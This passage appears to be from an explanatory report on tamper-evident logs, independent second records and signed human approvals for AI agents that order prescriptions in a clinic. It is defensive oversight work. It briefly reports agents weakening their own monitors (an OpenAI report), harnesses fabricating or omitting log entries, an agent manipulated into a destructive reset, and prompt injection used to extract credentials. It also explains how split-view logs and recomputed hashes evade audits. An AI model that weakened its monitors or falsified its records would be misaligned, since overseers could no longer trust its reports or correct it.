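If the clinic received its last checkpoint at 10:00, the vendor can replace any later entries, and the new ones will still match that checkpoint. Frequent checkpoints shorten the period in which this is possible. The interval only has to be shorter than the time it takes the vendor to learn that an entry is embarrassing. The lisinopril patient is unlikely to faint before the afternoon, so a checkpoint every ten minutes would probably have been enough, but it would be too slow if the vendor's monitoring detected the mismatched dose within seconds. The vendor might also delay a checkpoint and blame a network fault, so the clinic should expect checkpoints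 on a fixed schedule, even when the agent is idle, and investigate when one is missing.

A vendor that shows different logs to different readers is harder to catch. The vendor could keep one log in which the agent ordered 20 mg and another in which it ordered 10 mg, then give the clinic checkpoints from the first and the regulator checkpoints from the second. Both logs would pass every test described so far. Laurie and colleagues concede that a misbehaving log operator could do this to users of Certificate Transparency, and that each log is therefore still a trusted third party.

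The clinic and the regulator would discover the trick if they compared checkpoints. The vendor could not produce a consistency proof between the two logs and would have to maintain both indefinitely. *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), an Internet Engineering Task Force draft on logs of encryption keys, calls such a split "permanent and easily detectable". It is easy to detect only if people who have seen different versions communicate, and a clinic and a regulator might not do so until after an accident.

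Witnesses make the comparison automatic. As Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains, a witness is an independent system that signs a log's checkpoint only after checking that it is consistent with the last one it signed. One honest witness can verify that the log it sees only grows. To keep the vendor from showing them conflicting versions of the log, readers accept a checkpoint only if enough witnesses from an agreed group have signed it. If there are 15 witnesses and readers require 10 signatures, two conflicting checkpoints would need 20 signatures, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both. An honest witness would refuse, so the vendor would need at least five corrupt ones. This protection disappears if the clinic and the regulator rely on separate groups of witnesses, because the vendor could then show a different log to each group.

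Witnesses never read the entries, which is good for privacy but means they would sign a log that contains false ones. The network is also small, with 15 devices held by trusted custodians, all under one sponsoring team, according to Transparency.dev. Still, the tools are improving. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, notes that newer logs descended from Certificate Transparency have stronger protection against split views, and that their users check inclusion proofs directly instead of relying on the log's promise to add an entry.

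### Two designs for AI agents

The methods described so far are years or decades old and suit any kind of log. Two projects from 2026 apply them to AI agents.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format. Each record has twelve mandatory fields, which identify the agent, its version and the session, give the time, type, details and outcome of the action, and include the hash of the previous record. One field shows whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action, which matters because a log written afterwards can't show that a safety check came first. For systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, the draft requires a record before any action that changes something outside the agent, and a second record should give the result. Digital signatures are optional. Sharif estimates that each record takes about two milliseconds in total with signing,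 and that the mandatory fields take up 500 to 800 bytes.

The format's weak point is that it doesn't require an outside checkpoint. At the end of a session the software computes a hash over the whole session, but the draft only recommends storing it in a separate system. Each session also starts a new chain, so if the lisinopril renewal was its own session, the vendor could delete all of it without breaking a link anywhere else. At the two lowest of the draft's five trust levels, the agent may write its own records. A vendor could therefore adopt the format, advertise a tamper-evident log, and keep all the hashes on a server where its engineers could recompute them.

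The draft also has no official standing. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and Sharif, who works for CyberSecAI, submitted this one as an individual. The IETF's listing for the first version, from March 2026, showed no publication stream and no responsible director. The August revision expires on February 19, 2027, unless a new version replaces it.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype and tests it. The prototype records each event in eight parts, including the action the model proposed, the approver's identity and on-screen prompt, and the exact command the software sent. If the agent showed the physician 10 mg and ordered 20 mg, an investigator could see both doses in a single entry. The recorder links events in a hash chain and groups every hundred into a Merkle tree. It then chains the roots of the trees, so that a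 missing group leaves a gap. It places each checkpoint on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain.

The full system added little overhead, taking a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, against 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the software was preparing a checkpoint for the blockchain, but a call to a clinic's ordering interface would usually take longer. At the prices Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, checkpoints for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-fee blockchain and nearly $6,900 on the main Ethereum network. With one event per second and a checkpoint every hundred events, the vendor would have less than two minutes to rewrite anything before the next checkpoint.

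The tampering test used a log of 10,000 synthetic events. The researchers made each kind of change at ten places in the log and counted how many the verifier detected.

| Change to the log | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With outside checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
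| Keeping a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last entry because each event stores the hash of the one before it, and no later event existed to cover the last. The high scores in the first two columns apply only to a tamperer who changes an entry without updating the stored hashes. A vendor's engineer would recompute them. The bottom row is a better guide to that case, and it shows that the verifier caught nothing without an outside checkpoint. The log's length also happened to be an exact multiple of 100, so its last entry was already in a finished tree. In daily use, up to 99 recent entries would not yet be in one.

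The researchers also tested how easily an investigator could find relevant entries. A text search of the plain log for automated safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant, while a search by field returned just that one. A well-organized ordinary log would probably have done better than the plain one.

None of these tests involved healthcare. The workload was artificial, except for 38 events from real coding agents that the researchers used to check the overhead. They also didn't test the blockchain against cheaper alternatives. By their own analysis, its advantage is that the parties don't have to agree in advance on whom to trust. When they can agree, a timestamping authority or a shared log may be simpler and cheaper. A vendor and a clinic can name a checkpoint holder in their existing contract, so I see little reason for most clinics to use a blockchain.

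### Patient privacy in a log that nobody can change

The most serious objection to these logs in medicine is about confidentiality. Patients may want a record deleted, or the law may require it, but the logs are designed to make deletion conspicuous. Designers usually respond that the log can hold hashes instead of patient data. Sharif's format bars raw inputs and outputs from the records, and the draft describes the hash of an action's full content as irreversible.

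In practice, an attacker can recover guessable data from its SHA-256 hash without reversing the function, by hashing guesses until one matches. Suppose a record contains the hash of a patient's date of birth, drug and dose. A century has about 36,500 birth dates, so a thousand common combinations of drug and dose would give 36.5 million possibilities. A laptop computing a million hashes a second would try them all in under 40 seconds, or in a thousandth of a second if the attacker already knew the birth date. Long free text is much harder to guess, but an order for a common drug in a standard format is short and predictable. Inclusion proofs carry the same risk because they contain the hashes of neighboring entries, which may belong to other patients.

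The usual remedy is a salted commitment. For each entry m, the software picks a long random number r, called a salt, and logs only

c = H(r || m)

The vendor keeps r and m together in an ordinary database outside the log. With a 128-bit salt, a person who has only c would have to try about 3 × 10³⁸ values of r for every guess at the dose, which is infeasible. To prove the dose to an investigator, the vendor reveals r and m, and the investigator recomputes c. The vendor can't pass off 10 mg as the original dose, because it would have to find another salt that gives the same c. Each entry needs a fresh salt. If the software reused one, identical orders would have identical commitments, and opening one entry would expose the others to guessing.

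The checkpoint holder then receives only one hash for the whole log, and patient data stays with the vendor and the clinic. *Agent Flight Recorder* similarly keeps content outside the log and encrypts it with a separate key for each event. An auditor investigating three events gets three keys and can't open the rest. But its log contains a hash of the unencrypted content, so anyone who held that part of the log might still be able to guess the content of an event with few unpredictable details.

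Salts also make deletion easier. When a patient's data must be deleted, the vendor erases r and m, and the c that remains in the log does not reveal the dose. The chain stays intact because the software computed it from c. Sharif's alternative is a tombstone, a marker that replaces the deleted record and keeps the original's hash so that checking software will accept the break. The draft also recommends keeping the hash of the original content, if there was one. Without a salt, someone can sometimes guess the content from that hash, as with any other unsalted hash, so the draft's statement that a tombstone removes all personal data is too strong.

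Deleting a key does not always make the data it encrypted unreadable. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that their software derives the key for each event from a key for the whole group of events, so an erased event key can be derived again as long as the group key survives. The group key in turn comes from a master secret. A vendor that wants to erase one patient's records would have to delete the encrypted content and every backup of it, or replace keys that also protect other patients' entries.

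Salts leave the rest of the entry readable. A time, a clinic and a tool name can be revealing if the clinic treats only HIV, and a series of such entries shows how often someone needs a prescription. The law is also unsettled on whether a commitment still counts as personal data once the salt is gone. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions for data that an organization must keep by law. Those exceptions will cover much of a medical record, but perhaps not every detail in an agent log. Bindschaedler and colleagues decline to claim that erasing keys satisfies the regulation, because that depends on the country, the remaining data and the retention policy.

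Erasing data for privacy is technically the same act as destroying evidence. If the vendor deletes the salt and the content of entry 3, the investigator can still use the log to prove that the agent did something at 10:05, but not to learn the dose. A vendor could do this because it received a genuine request, because its retention period had ended, or because it had heard about the complaint. The clinic can reduce the risk by requiring the vendor to log every deletion with a reason and to suspend deletions as soon as anyone reports harm. It could also keep its own encrypted copy of the content, but it would then hold more patient data for longer.

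## The case for a second record that the agent's operator does not write

A tamper-evident log protects only the entries it contains. If the vendor's software had never written an entry for the 10:05 order, the hash chain would still run unbroken from the physician's approval to the next patient's request, the checkpoints would match, and the clinic's nightly check would pass. Some researchers therefore want a system outside the control of the agent and its operator to keep a second record of the same actions.

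### Integrity, occurrence and completeness

Financial auditors check a company's books for occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, and completeness, meaning that no events are missing. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) takes this distinction from the international auditing standard ISA 315 and applies it to agent logs. To test occurrence, an auditor might pick a sale from the books and look for its delivery note, while to test completeness, she would pick a delivery note from the warehouse and look for the sale in the books. She has to start outside the books because she cannot find an omitted sale by reading them alone.

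A log entry has integrity if nobody has changed it since it was written. If the software records 10 mg when the agent orders 20 mg, the false entry still has integrity. A hash chain with outside checkpoints is good evidence of integrity, but little evidence that the recorded events happened or that the record is complete.

*AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, also requires an auditor to test the accuracy and completeness of information supplied by the company being audited, or to test the controls over that information. If the company passes on an electronic record that it received from an outsider, the auditor must evaluate whether the record is reliable. By the same reasoning, a pharmacy record is better evidence if the investigator gets it from the pharmacy than if the vendor forwards it.

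### How an honest log loses entries

Entries can go missing even when nobody is dishonest. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a service that decides whether an agent's tool call may go ahead and writes each decision to a hash chain. Shaw made the service or the systems it depends on fail in 13 ways across 70 runs, and compared 155,946 requests with the chain. The service saved each decision to disk before returning it, and returned no decision if the save failed. Under that rule, the chain contained every decision that a client had received.

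Shaw then changed one database setting so that the database confirmed each entry before storing it safely. In five runs with a database crash, the record lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run. Every chain still passed verification, because a chain remains valid when entries are missing from its end. A checkpoint stored externally after those entries would have exposed the loss, but the database can easily crash before that checkpoint is stored.

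Because the service saves each decision before answering, the chain contained 287 decisions for which the client never got an answer and another 4,548 whose answers arrived after the client's two-second deadline. An investigator who finds "allowed" in such a log therefore cannot assume that the order went out. Shaw ran everything on one laptop and assumed an honest operator. Actions that bypass the service also leave no entry in the log.

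### Why a valid log cannot prove that every action complied

Zhao starts with claims that vendors make about their agents, such as "every action is logged". An outsider can check a claim only if it specifies four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The lisinopril vendor might claim, for example, that every renewal the agent ordered in November was for the dose on the patient's current medication list.

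An auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every such action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record.

The proof assumes that the audited party, here the vendor, writes its own log and may sign it. The vendor may leave out actions but does not invent them. The proof also assumes that an independent writer, such as the pharmacy, accurately records whatever passes through it, and that the vendor cannot alter or forge that record.

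Suppose the vendor's log for November contains 400 renewals, all for the correct dose, and every signature and hash is valid. In a second version of November, the agent also ordered a 401st renewal at double the dose, and the vendor's software did not log it. The log, signatures, chain and checkpoints are the same in both versions, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, which leaves only "undecidable". Stronger cryptography does not help, because the 401st renewal never entered the data it protects.

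The mathematics is simple, but the result depends almost entirely on the premise that the agent could have acted without leaving a trace in the log or in any other record the auditor reads. A vendor could reply that its software makes this impossible. That may be true, but the auditor needs evidence of it from a source other than the log. The result also assumes that the vendor never invents entries, which seems generous, since the engineer who changes 20 mg to 10 mg is inventing an entry. Dropping this assumption would only strengthen the result, because a vendor that can also invent entries has more ways to make a bad month look like a good one.

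Refuting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the pharmacy received an order for 20 mg, the medication list showed 10 mg, and the records establish that the agent sent the order, then the November claim is false, even if half of the month's other records are lost. Supporting the claim would require an account of every renewal that month. Zhao adds that when the violation is something missing, such as an order with no permission on file, the record that should hold the permission must be complete. Otherwise, the permission may have existed and its record been lost.

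The conditions in the proof are necessary but not sufficient. The paper's example, about a firm whose agent emails documents, is hypothetical. Nobody has yet tested whether auditors who use the method reach better verdicts.

### An experiment with an outside ledger

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested a second record on working agents. The software that runs an agent, called a harness, passes messages to and from the model, calls tools and usually writes the log. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness's log and then made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it omitted something the model had written, and in another 14 it added something the model had not written. The chain verified in all 28 runs, but a ledger that the researchers kept outside the harness exposed the falsehood each time.

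The outside ledger recorded the harness's traffic with the model, as well as the programs it started and the files it changed. The harness could not avoid either recording point. A mechanical check then compared the ledger with the harness's own log. Anything found only in the ledger was an omission from the log, and anything found only in the log was a fabrication or an alteration.

The 28 runs were an easy test because the researchers knew in advance what was false, so they went on to harder ones. The check caught 109 of 115 altered records that it had not seen before. But with the exceptions that the researchers had named beforehand, it also raised an alarm on 37 of 115 unaltered records. Further exceptions, written after the researchers had read the records, reduced that to one. They then set all the rules in advance and ran agents with a model from another company. The check caught 64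 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. When a model that had the rules wrote 100 fabrications over two rounds, the original check missed 35. A repaired version, finalized before the second round, caught all 50 in that round.

Careful reading was a poor substitute for a second record. The best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the genuine ones. Human readers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37% and 10%.

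I find the accidental omissions more worrying than the planted ones. The researchers ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, unmodified. In 19 of 28 runs with the last company's model, it lost tool calls that the model had requested. Its logs looked orderly, and the researchers noticed the losses only because of the outside ledger. They also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

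The experiment is a limited guide to clinics because the agents did coding tasks of at most seven minutes, with no patient data or clinical software. The ledger also left out some information. For example, it recorded only whether the last program in a run had succeeded or failed, not what it printed. More importantly, whoever ran the test controlled the ledger, even though it was outside the harness, and the design assumes that this party is honest. A vendor that kept such a ledger on its own servers would catch faults in its software, but the clinic would still have to trust the vendor. Dai and colleagues partly addressed this by retrieving the model company's stored copies of 708 calls, all of which matched the ledger exactly. However, a model company can confirm only what the agent's model requested, not what the pharmacy received.

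The title refers to the courtroom rule against relying on a party's own account of its conduct. The analogy is a little strict, because courts make an exception for routine business records.

### Reconstructing events when the log is missing

An investigator without a log might try to work out what happened from what the agents left behind. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports how much can be recovered from text that several agents wrote together. The method adds a faint statistical pattern to each agent's choice of words as it writes. An auditor with the right key can later use these patterns to estimate which agent wrote which passage.

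With groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text units correctly. With all agent identifiers removed, it attributed 22% to 24% correctly, compared with 4% or less for competing methods. The method might therefore help to show which of a vendor's agents drafted a message to the lisinopril patient. It could not recover the dose in an order that nobody logged, and the paper states that the method cannot check compliance or repair an altered record. Zhao and the other researchers tested only tools they had built themselves.

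### Connecting the log to decisions about the agent

Even a complete record of the order would not show why the agent was using a particular model or set of instructions that morning. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording technical events and management decisions in one chronological log. Technical events include new model versions and changed prompts. Management decisions are approvals, waivers of a normal safeguard, and formal statements that someone has met a requirement. The entry for each decision names the person responsible and gives the reason, any conditions, and identifiers for the model and installation concerned.

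In one of their scenarios, an assistant drafts visit notes for primary care doctors. Several months after its introduction, a hospital's safety office notices that patients with abnormal test results are getting late follow-up, often after visits where the doctor used the assistant. With the combined log, investigators could see which version produced the notes, when someone changed its templates, and who approved its expansion beyond the first small group of doctors. They would still have to read the charts to find out whether the assistant caused the delays.

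These approvals are for introducing a system, not for a particular prescription. In the lisinopril case, they could show that the vendor had released a new version the night before and that the clinic's medical director had agreed to it, but not that anybody had approved the 20 mg dose. The proposal also relies too much on the hash chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has truncated the log, but Shaw's crashes produced truncated chains that still passed verification.

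Their suggestion for organizations that cannot share full logs is more useful here. Each could publish a signed pointer, a reference to a particular log entry plus a few nonsensitive fields. The vendor and the clinic could then link their records of the same event without exchanging their full logs.

### Matching the clinic's records

The clinic doesn't need to build a second system to record prescriptions, because the EHR, the pharmacy's system and the prescribing network already do. The network is an intermediary that carries electronic prescriptions from clinics to pharmacies. The draft of R6, the next release of HL7's widely used standard for exchanging health data, recommends that every application and service involved in an event record it. The draft treats duplicate entries as helpful, because an event with fewer records than expected may indicate a problem.

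| Second writer | What it can ordinarily confirm | What it cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| EHR | The order as the clinic's interface received it, and the account that sent it | What the vendor's screen showed the physician |
| Prescribing network | The prescription as it left the clinic's system, and when | Anything the agent did before that |
| Pharmacy | The prescription as it arrived, and what the pharmacist dispensed | Where an error arose earlier |

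To compare the records, the clinic needs a correlation identifier, a reference number that every system keeps with the order. In the hypothetical example below, the agent log shows 10 mg for the lisinopril order, either because an engineer changed the entry or because the software wrote the wrong dose to begin with.

| Request number | Agent log | Pharmacy record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4417 | Lisinopril 10 mg | Lisinopril 20 mg | Doses differ |
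| 4418 | Metformin 500 mg | Metformin 500 mg | Match |
| 4419 | Amlodipine 5 mg | None | Logged but not received |
| 4420 | None | Atorvastatin 40 mg | Received but not logged |

Both records contain three orders, so comparing totals would not reveal a problem. Looking up each order from the agent log in the pharmacy's record reveals the discrepancies in orders 4417 and 4419. Order 4420 turns up only when the pharmacy's orders are checked against the agent log. An investigator with only the vendor's log, however well protected, would never learn that 4420 existed.

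A mismatch is a reason to investigate, but it may be innocent. The amlodipine order could have failed in transit, or the patient could have asked for another pharmacy. The order could also resemble the decisions in Shaw's test that reached the log but not the client. The atorvastatin order could be more serious. The log may have dropped the entry, the agent may have sent the order by a route the log does not cover, or a person may have used the agent's account.

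For the lisinopril order, the clinic's copy of what its ordering interface received is the most informative record. If that copy shows 20 mg, the agent sent 20 mg and the vendor's log is false. If it shows 10 mg and the network's copy shows 20 mg, the dose changed inside the clinic's own system. The copy has to include the dose, because an EHR audit entry that records only "order placed" would not show which dose the interface received. Nian and colleagues point out that one missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check, however many events the log contains.

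But the clinic writes the EHR's records and would prefer them to show that 20 mg arrived from the vendor. Bindschaedler and colleagues similarly point out that the integrity checks in Amazon's log service for cloud customers rely on trust in Amazon, so they fail if Amazon is a party to the dispute. The prescribing network has less at stake, but it sees the order only after the clinic's system has handled it, so its copy cannot show whether the agent or the interface introduced the error. If the clinic and the vendor exchanged checkpoints, neither could rewrite its record of what happened at 10:05 after the complaint, though either could still have recorded it falsely at the time.

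The clinic should also agree on the matching rules with the vendor before anything goes wrong. Retries can create two log entries for one prescription, an order sent just before midnight may reach the pharmacy the next day, and a pharmacist may properly substitute an equivalent product. The 37 false alarms in the *Hearsay* experiment suggest that a clinic's first set of rules would need a trial period.

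### Shared accounts, gaps and bypasses

A second record is much less useful if it cannot distinguish the agent from a person. The Imprivata survey found that agents often act under a clinician's identity, so if the EHR lists the physician as the sender of the atorvastatin order, either she or the agent may have sent it. In Zhao's email example, the agent's log passes verification and contains three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The verdict on the fourth email is "undecidable" because someone other than the agent may have used the account. The remedy is for the second writer to record which software made the request and whose authority it used.

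The second log may also have gaps, but a gap in either log usually shows up as a mismatch with the other, whereas a gap in a lone log goes unnoticed. If the agent log and the pharmacy's system each miss one order in a thousand, and the misses are unrelated, both will miss the same order about once in a million. Network failures that affect both at once would make shared misses more frequent. The agreement between the vendor and the clinic should therefore require each side to record its own outages, so that an investigator can distinguish an hour with no activity from an hour when records were lost.

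Bypasses are harder to deal with. A gateway relays the agent's requests and records only the requests that go through it. In the later *Hearsay* runs, the researchers confined each agent to a network whose only exit was the recording system, and no other connection succeeded in 84 runs. A clinic cannot easily copy this if the agent can also log in to an insurer's website, send a fax or use a physician's browser. The pharmacy's record covers an order that arrives by any route, but the clinic has to know which pharmacy to ask. Changes to a chart may leave no trace outside the EHR.

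In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the systems that monitored them, which is a good reason to deny an agent permission to change the second record. Few developers publicly describe checks that are independent of the agent. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 papers, manuals and other public documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what the agent did, but only four clearly described an independent check on the results. The sample was not representative, and companies may have controls they do not publish.

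### Cost and privacy

The cost objection is weaker for prescriptions than for most other actions, because the EHR, the network and the pharmacy already keep their own records. The clinic would pay mainly for matching them and for staff to look into mismatches. An additional gateway costs more, though speed should rarely be a problem. *Auditable Agents* reports that its gateway added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each call. Shaw's service handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer, or about 210,000 an hour, far more than a clinic's renewals would need. Storage needs can exceed estimates. Dai and colleagues calculated that their ledger needed to be only slightly larger than the logs it checked, but the stored version took up 2.78 times as much space.

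Privacy is the stronger objection, because a gateway that keeps everything the agent sends could hold much of the patient's chart. Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields needed for the verdict, with limits on access and retention. For renewals, these could be the request number, the software that sent the order, the drug, the dose and the time. The patient's name could stay in the EHR, although the request number could still be used to find it. This short record would have exposed the wrong lisinopril dose, but it would not show an investigator whether the agent had read the patient's kidney results before ordering. The clinic has to decide in advance which questions the second record should answer, since it will have only the vendor's log for the rest.

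## The case for a person approving each consequential action

Comparing the agent's log with the pharmacy's record would reveal the mistaken 20 mg lisinopril order, but probably after the patient had taken the first tablets. If a physician had to approve the exact order before it left the clinic, the error might never reach the pharmacy. This is the main argument for requiring a named person to approve any action that affects a patient before an agent takes it, and for having software outside the agent's control block actions without that approval.

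On this view, prescriptions, changes to a chart, messages to patients and requests to insurers would need approval, but looking up open appointment slots would not. Reading a chart is harder to classify, because it can breach a patient's privacy without changing the treatment. The approver should be someone who would answer for the decision anyway, such as a physician, who answers to a licensing board for her prescriptions no matter who or what drafts them.

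Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue from a review of 89 sources that a system should check at each tool call whether an agent may act, instead of relying on a broad permission issued when the agent starts. They distinguish authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, from authorization, which establishes whether the requester may take that particular action. At 10:05 the clinic's ordering interface could authenticate the vendor's agent correctly and still accept a dose that nobody had authorized. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to trace every consequential action to a human, check that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all of this. Their argument does not strictly require a person to approve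 every action, since software could check each call against limits that a person set earlier.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for an approval to protect against a faulty or compromised agent. The agent must be unable to produce the approval itself, and the approval must cover exactly the action the system then carries out. The second condition comes from European payment law. When a customer approves an online payment with a code, the bank must link the code to the amount and the payee, the customer must see both, and a change to either invalidates the code. An approval tied in the same way to the patient, drug and dose is an argument-bound approval.

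### From a proposed order to a released one

The procedure needs an approval service and a gateway, both outside the vendor's control. The clinic might run them, or pay another company to do so. For the lisinopril renewal, it would work like this:

1. At 10:01 the agent proposes the order. It sends the approval service a draft with the patient's identifier, the drug, the dose of 10 mg, the quantity, the directions and the pharmacy. The agent has no direct connection to the ordering interface.
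2. The approval service converts the draft to a standard format, stores it and computes its hash. If the agent has written an explanation, the service keeps it separate from the hashed details.
3. The service builds the physician's approval screen from the stored draft, so she reads "lisinopril 10 mg" and not the agent's summary of what it wants to do.
4. At 10:02 she signs the hash with a passkey, a secret key that stays on her phone or another device and that only she can unlock.
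5. Her signature also covers a single-use number and an expiry time, here 10:12.
6. When the agent asks to send the order, the gateway compares it with the approval and releases it only if they match.
7. The approval service and the gateway log the approval and the order under the same correlation identifier, 4417.

In symbols, if a is the order on her screen, n the single-use number and t the expiry time, the physician signs

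m = H(a || n || t)

When the agent submits an order a′ for release, the gateway computes the hash H(a′ || n || t). It releases the order only if this hash equals m, the physician's signature on m is valid, the current time is before t, and nobody has used n before.

Suppose the agent submits 20 mg at 10:05. The new hash does not equal m, so the gateway refuses the order and the pharmacy receives nothing. The log then holds a signed approval for 10 mg and a refused order for 20 mg under number 4417. An investigator could see from the log what the physician approved, without having to infer it from her habits.

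Some designs prevent the agent from submitting an order different from the one approved. The gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues executes only the stored version. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes similar software that saves the complete call, pauses the task and resumes from the saved copy after approval. The agent can do other tasks while it waits, and it receives the reason if the approver refuses. In scripted attacks, Kodathala and colleagues found that their gateway stopped substituted actions and reused approvals, while approvals not tied to an action's details let both through every time. The approvers in these tests were simulations and language models, so the results apply to the mechanism but don't show how clinicians would use it.

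The gateway would stop only one of the three errors that could explain the lisinopril case.

| What went wrong | What the physician signed | What the gateway does |
|---|---|---|
| The agent showed 10 mg and then sent 20 mg | 10 mg | Refuses the order |
| The screen showed 20 mg and the physician did not notice | 20 mg | Releases the order |
| The ordering interface turned a correct 10 mg order into 20 mg | 10 mg | Releases the correct order, before the error occurs |

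If the physician overlooked the dose, the signed record would show what her credential approved, but not whether she read it. To catch a fault in the ordering interface, a later system would have to repeat the comparison. The prescribing network or the pharmacy could do this if it received the signed details with the order. It would need to compare the drug and dose field by field, because converting the order to another format would change its hash.

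The single-use number prevents an agent that retries after an error from ordering the same drug twice. It also complicates recovery if the connection drops after the gateway releases the order but before the ordering interface replies. Resending the order might duplicate it, but doing nothing might leave the patient without tablets. The gateway should look up number 4417 in the ordering interface before it requests another approval from the physician.

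The expiry time deals with changes in the patient's condition. Lisinopril can raise potassium, so a blood result showing high potassium that arrives at 10:03 might be a good reason to withhold the drug, even though the order would still match the approval. A short expiry reduces this risk, though for some drugs the gateway should probably also check for new results before releasing the order.

Part of this procedure already operates in the NHS Electronic Prescription Service. Under the NHS's guidance for software suppliers, *How to embed a signature within a prescription*, the supplier's system sends the complete prescription to a separate "prepare" service, which returns a hash, a timestamp and the name of the signature algorithm to use. The supplier's system then obtains the signature, adds it to the prescription and sends both to the NHS's central system, according to NHS Digital's *EPS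 prescriber developer guide*. NHS Digital's *Electronic Prescription Service*, the official listing for one of the service's interfaces, requires a healthcare worker to be present and authenticated with a smartcard or a modern alternative. An agent could therefore assemble a prescription, but a person would still have to be there to send it. The scheme covers only prescriptions, so a clinic would need something else for an agent's chart edits and insurance requests.

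### Why a click is weaker than a grant

In the original lisinopril case, the physician gave a confirmation by clicking a button in the vendor's product, and the vendor's software recorded it. A grant is a permission that states what the agent may do, and a system outside the agent's control issues and records it. A software fault or an engineer editing the vendor's database can create a record of a confirmation that nobody gave. To produce a false grant, someone would also have to deceive or break into the other system.

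Kodathala and colleagues describe a failure of this kind from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which researchers attacked working agents. An agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset and then double-checked, but it asked in a conversation where someone other than its owner could answer. The person who had requested the reset, who was not the owner, gave both confirmations.

Two emails in Zhao's hypothetical example show the same distinction. A firm's policy allows its agent to email an attachment to an outsider only if a signed-in person has first approved a grant that names the recipient and contains the attachment's hash. At 10:02:11, the authorization server, which issues the grants, recorded an approval for email tx-19. The mail gateway delivered the email four seconds later, to the same recipient and with the same attachment hash. Three separately written records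 agree, so tx-19 complied with the policy.

Email tx-23 looks almost as well documented in the agent's log, with a named user, a time and a confirmation from the agent's chat window. But the authorization server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant for it, so the email broke the policy. Zhao notes that the user may well have wanted to send it, and that the verdict concerns only whether the firm has the evidence its policy requires.

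Zhao also proves a general condition. If a policy requires a person to approve each action and its details, an auditor cannot properly conclude that every action complied unless the independent records show such an approval for each one. The proof works like the one about the unlogged 401st renewal. If only the vendor's database records approvals, it could look the same whether or not the physician gave a particular one. An independent record of "lisinopril renewal approved" without the dose is also not enough, because the physician might have approved 10 mg.

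A grant can also be too broad. If the clinic's authorization server issued the grant "This agent may order medication for the clinic's patients until 5 p.m.," then the grant is genuine and covers the 20 mg order without stating a dose. A checkable approval therefore has to state the dose and come from a system that the agent does not control.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is working on how to record such permissions for agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) builds mainly on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a user authorize one program to act for her in another without giving it her password. By September 2026, the IETF's working group on software workload identity had adopted the draft and renamed it draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The first version under that name, which Zhao quotes, states that confirmations in an agent's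 interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

The July text, *AI-Auth* (Kasselman, 2026), already contained this rule and explained how to follow it. Software must tie the confirmation to a grant from the authorization server, which could, for example, send a request to an authenticator app on the user's phone. The language model must have no access to the credentials that open its tools, because a malicious instruction hidden in a document could trick it into revealing them. The draft also describes transaction tokens, short-lived permissions that stop working if someone changes the transaction details. Its example is a payment amount, but the tokens could protect a dose in the same way.

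The draft is weaker on two points that matter for prescriptions. Its minimum audit fields include the action requested and the decision but, as Zhao points out, not details such as the recipient of an email. A clinic could log "order medication: allowed" without the dose and still meet the minimum. *AI-Auth* also concedes that the phone method it recommends does not fit well when an agent needs confirmation partway through a task, as a renewal agent would.

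The draft lets the authorization server determine when to prompt the user and leaves the policy to each organization, so it does not support the view that a person should approve every consequential action either. A working group has adopted the draft, which gives it more standing than an individual's proposal, but it is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

### Signatures that US rules already require

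Parts of American health regulation, such as the FDA's rule for electronic records (21 CFR Part 11), have long tied a named person's signature to a particular record. *Signature manifestations* (eCFR, section 11.50) requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. Section 11.70 requires signatures to be linked to their records so that no one can cut out a signature and attach it to a different record "by ordinary means" (FDA, 2024). Other sections require each signature to be unique to one person and used only by that person.

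The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) is much more specific about electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs, such as opioids and many sleeping pills. The eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions* (2010) sets out its rules, 21 CFR Part 1311, in full.

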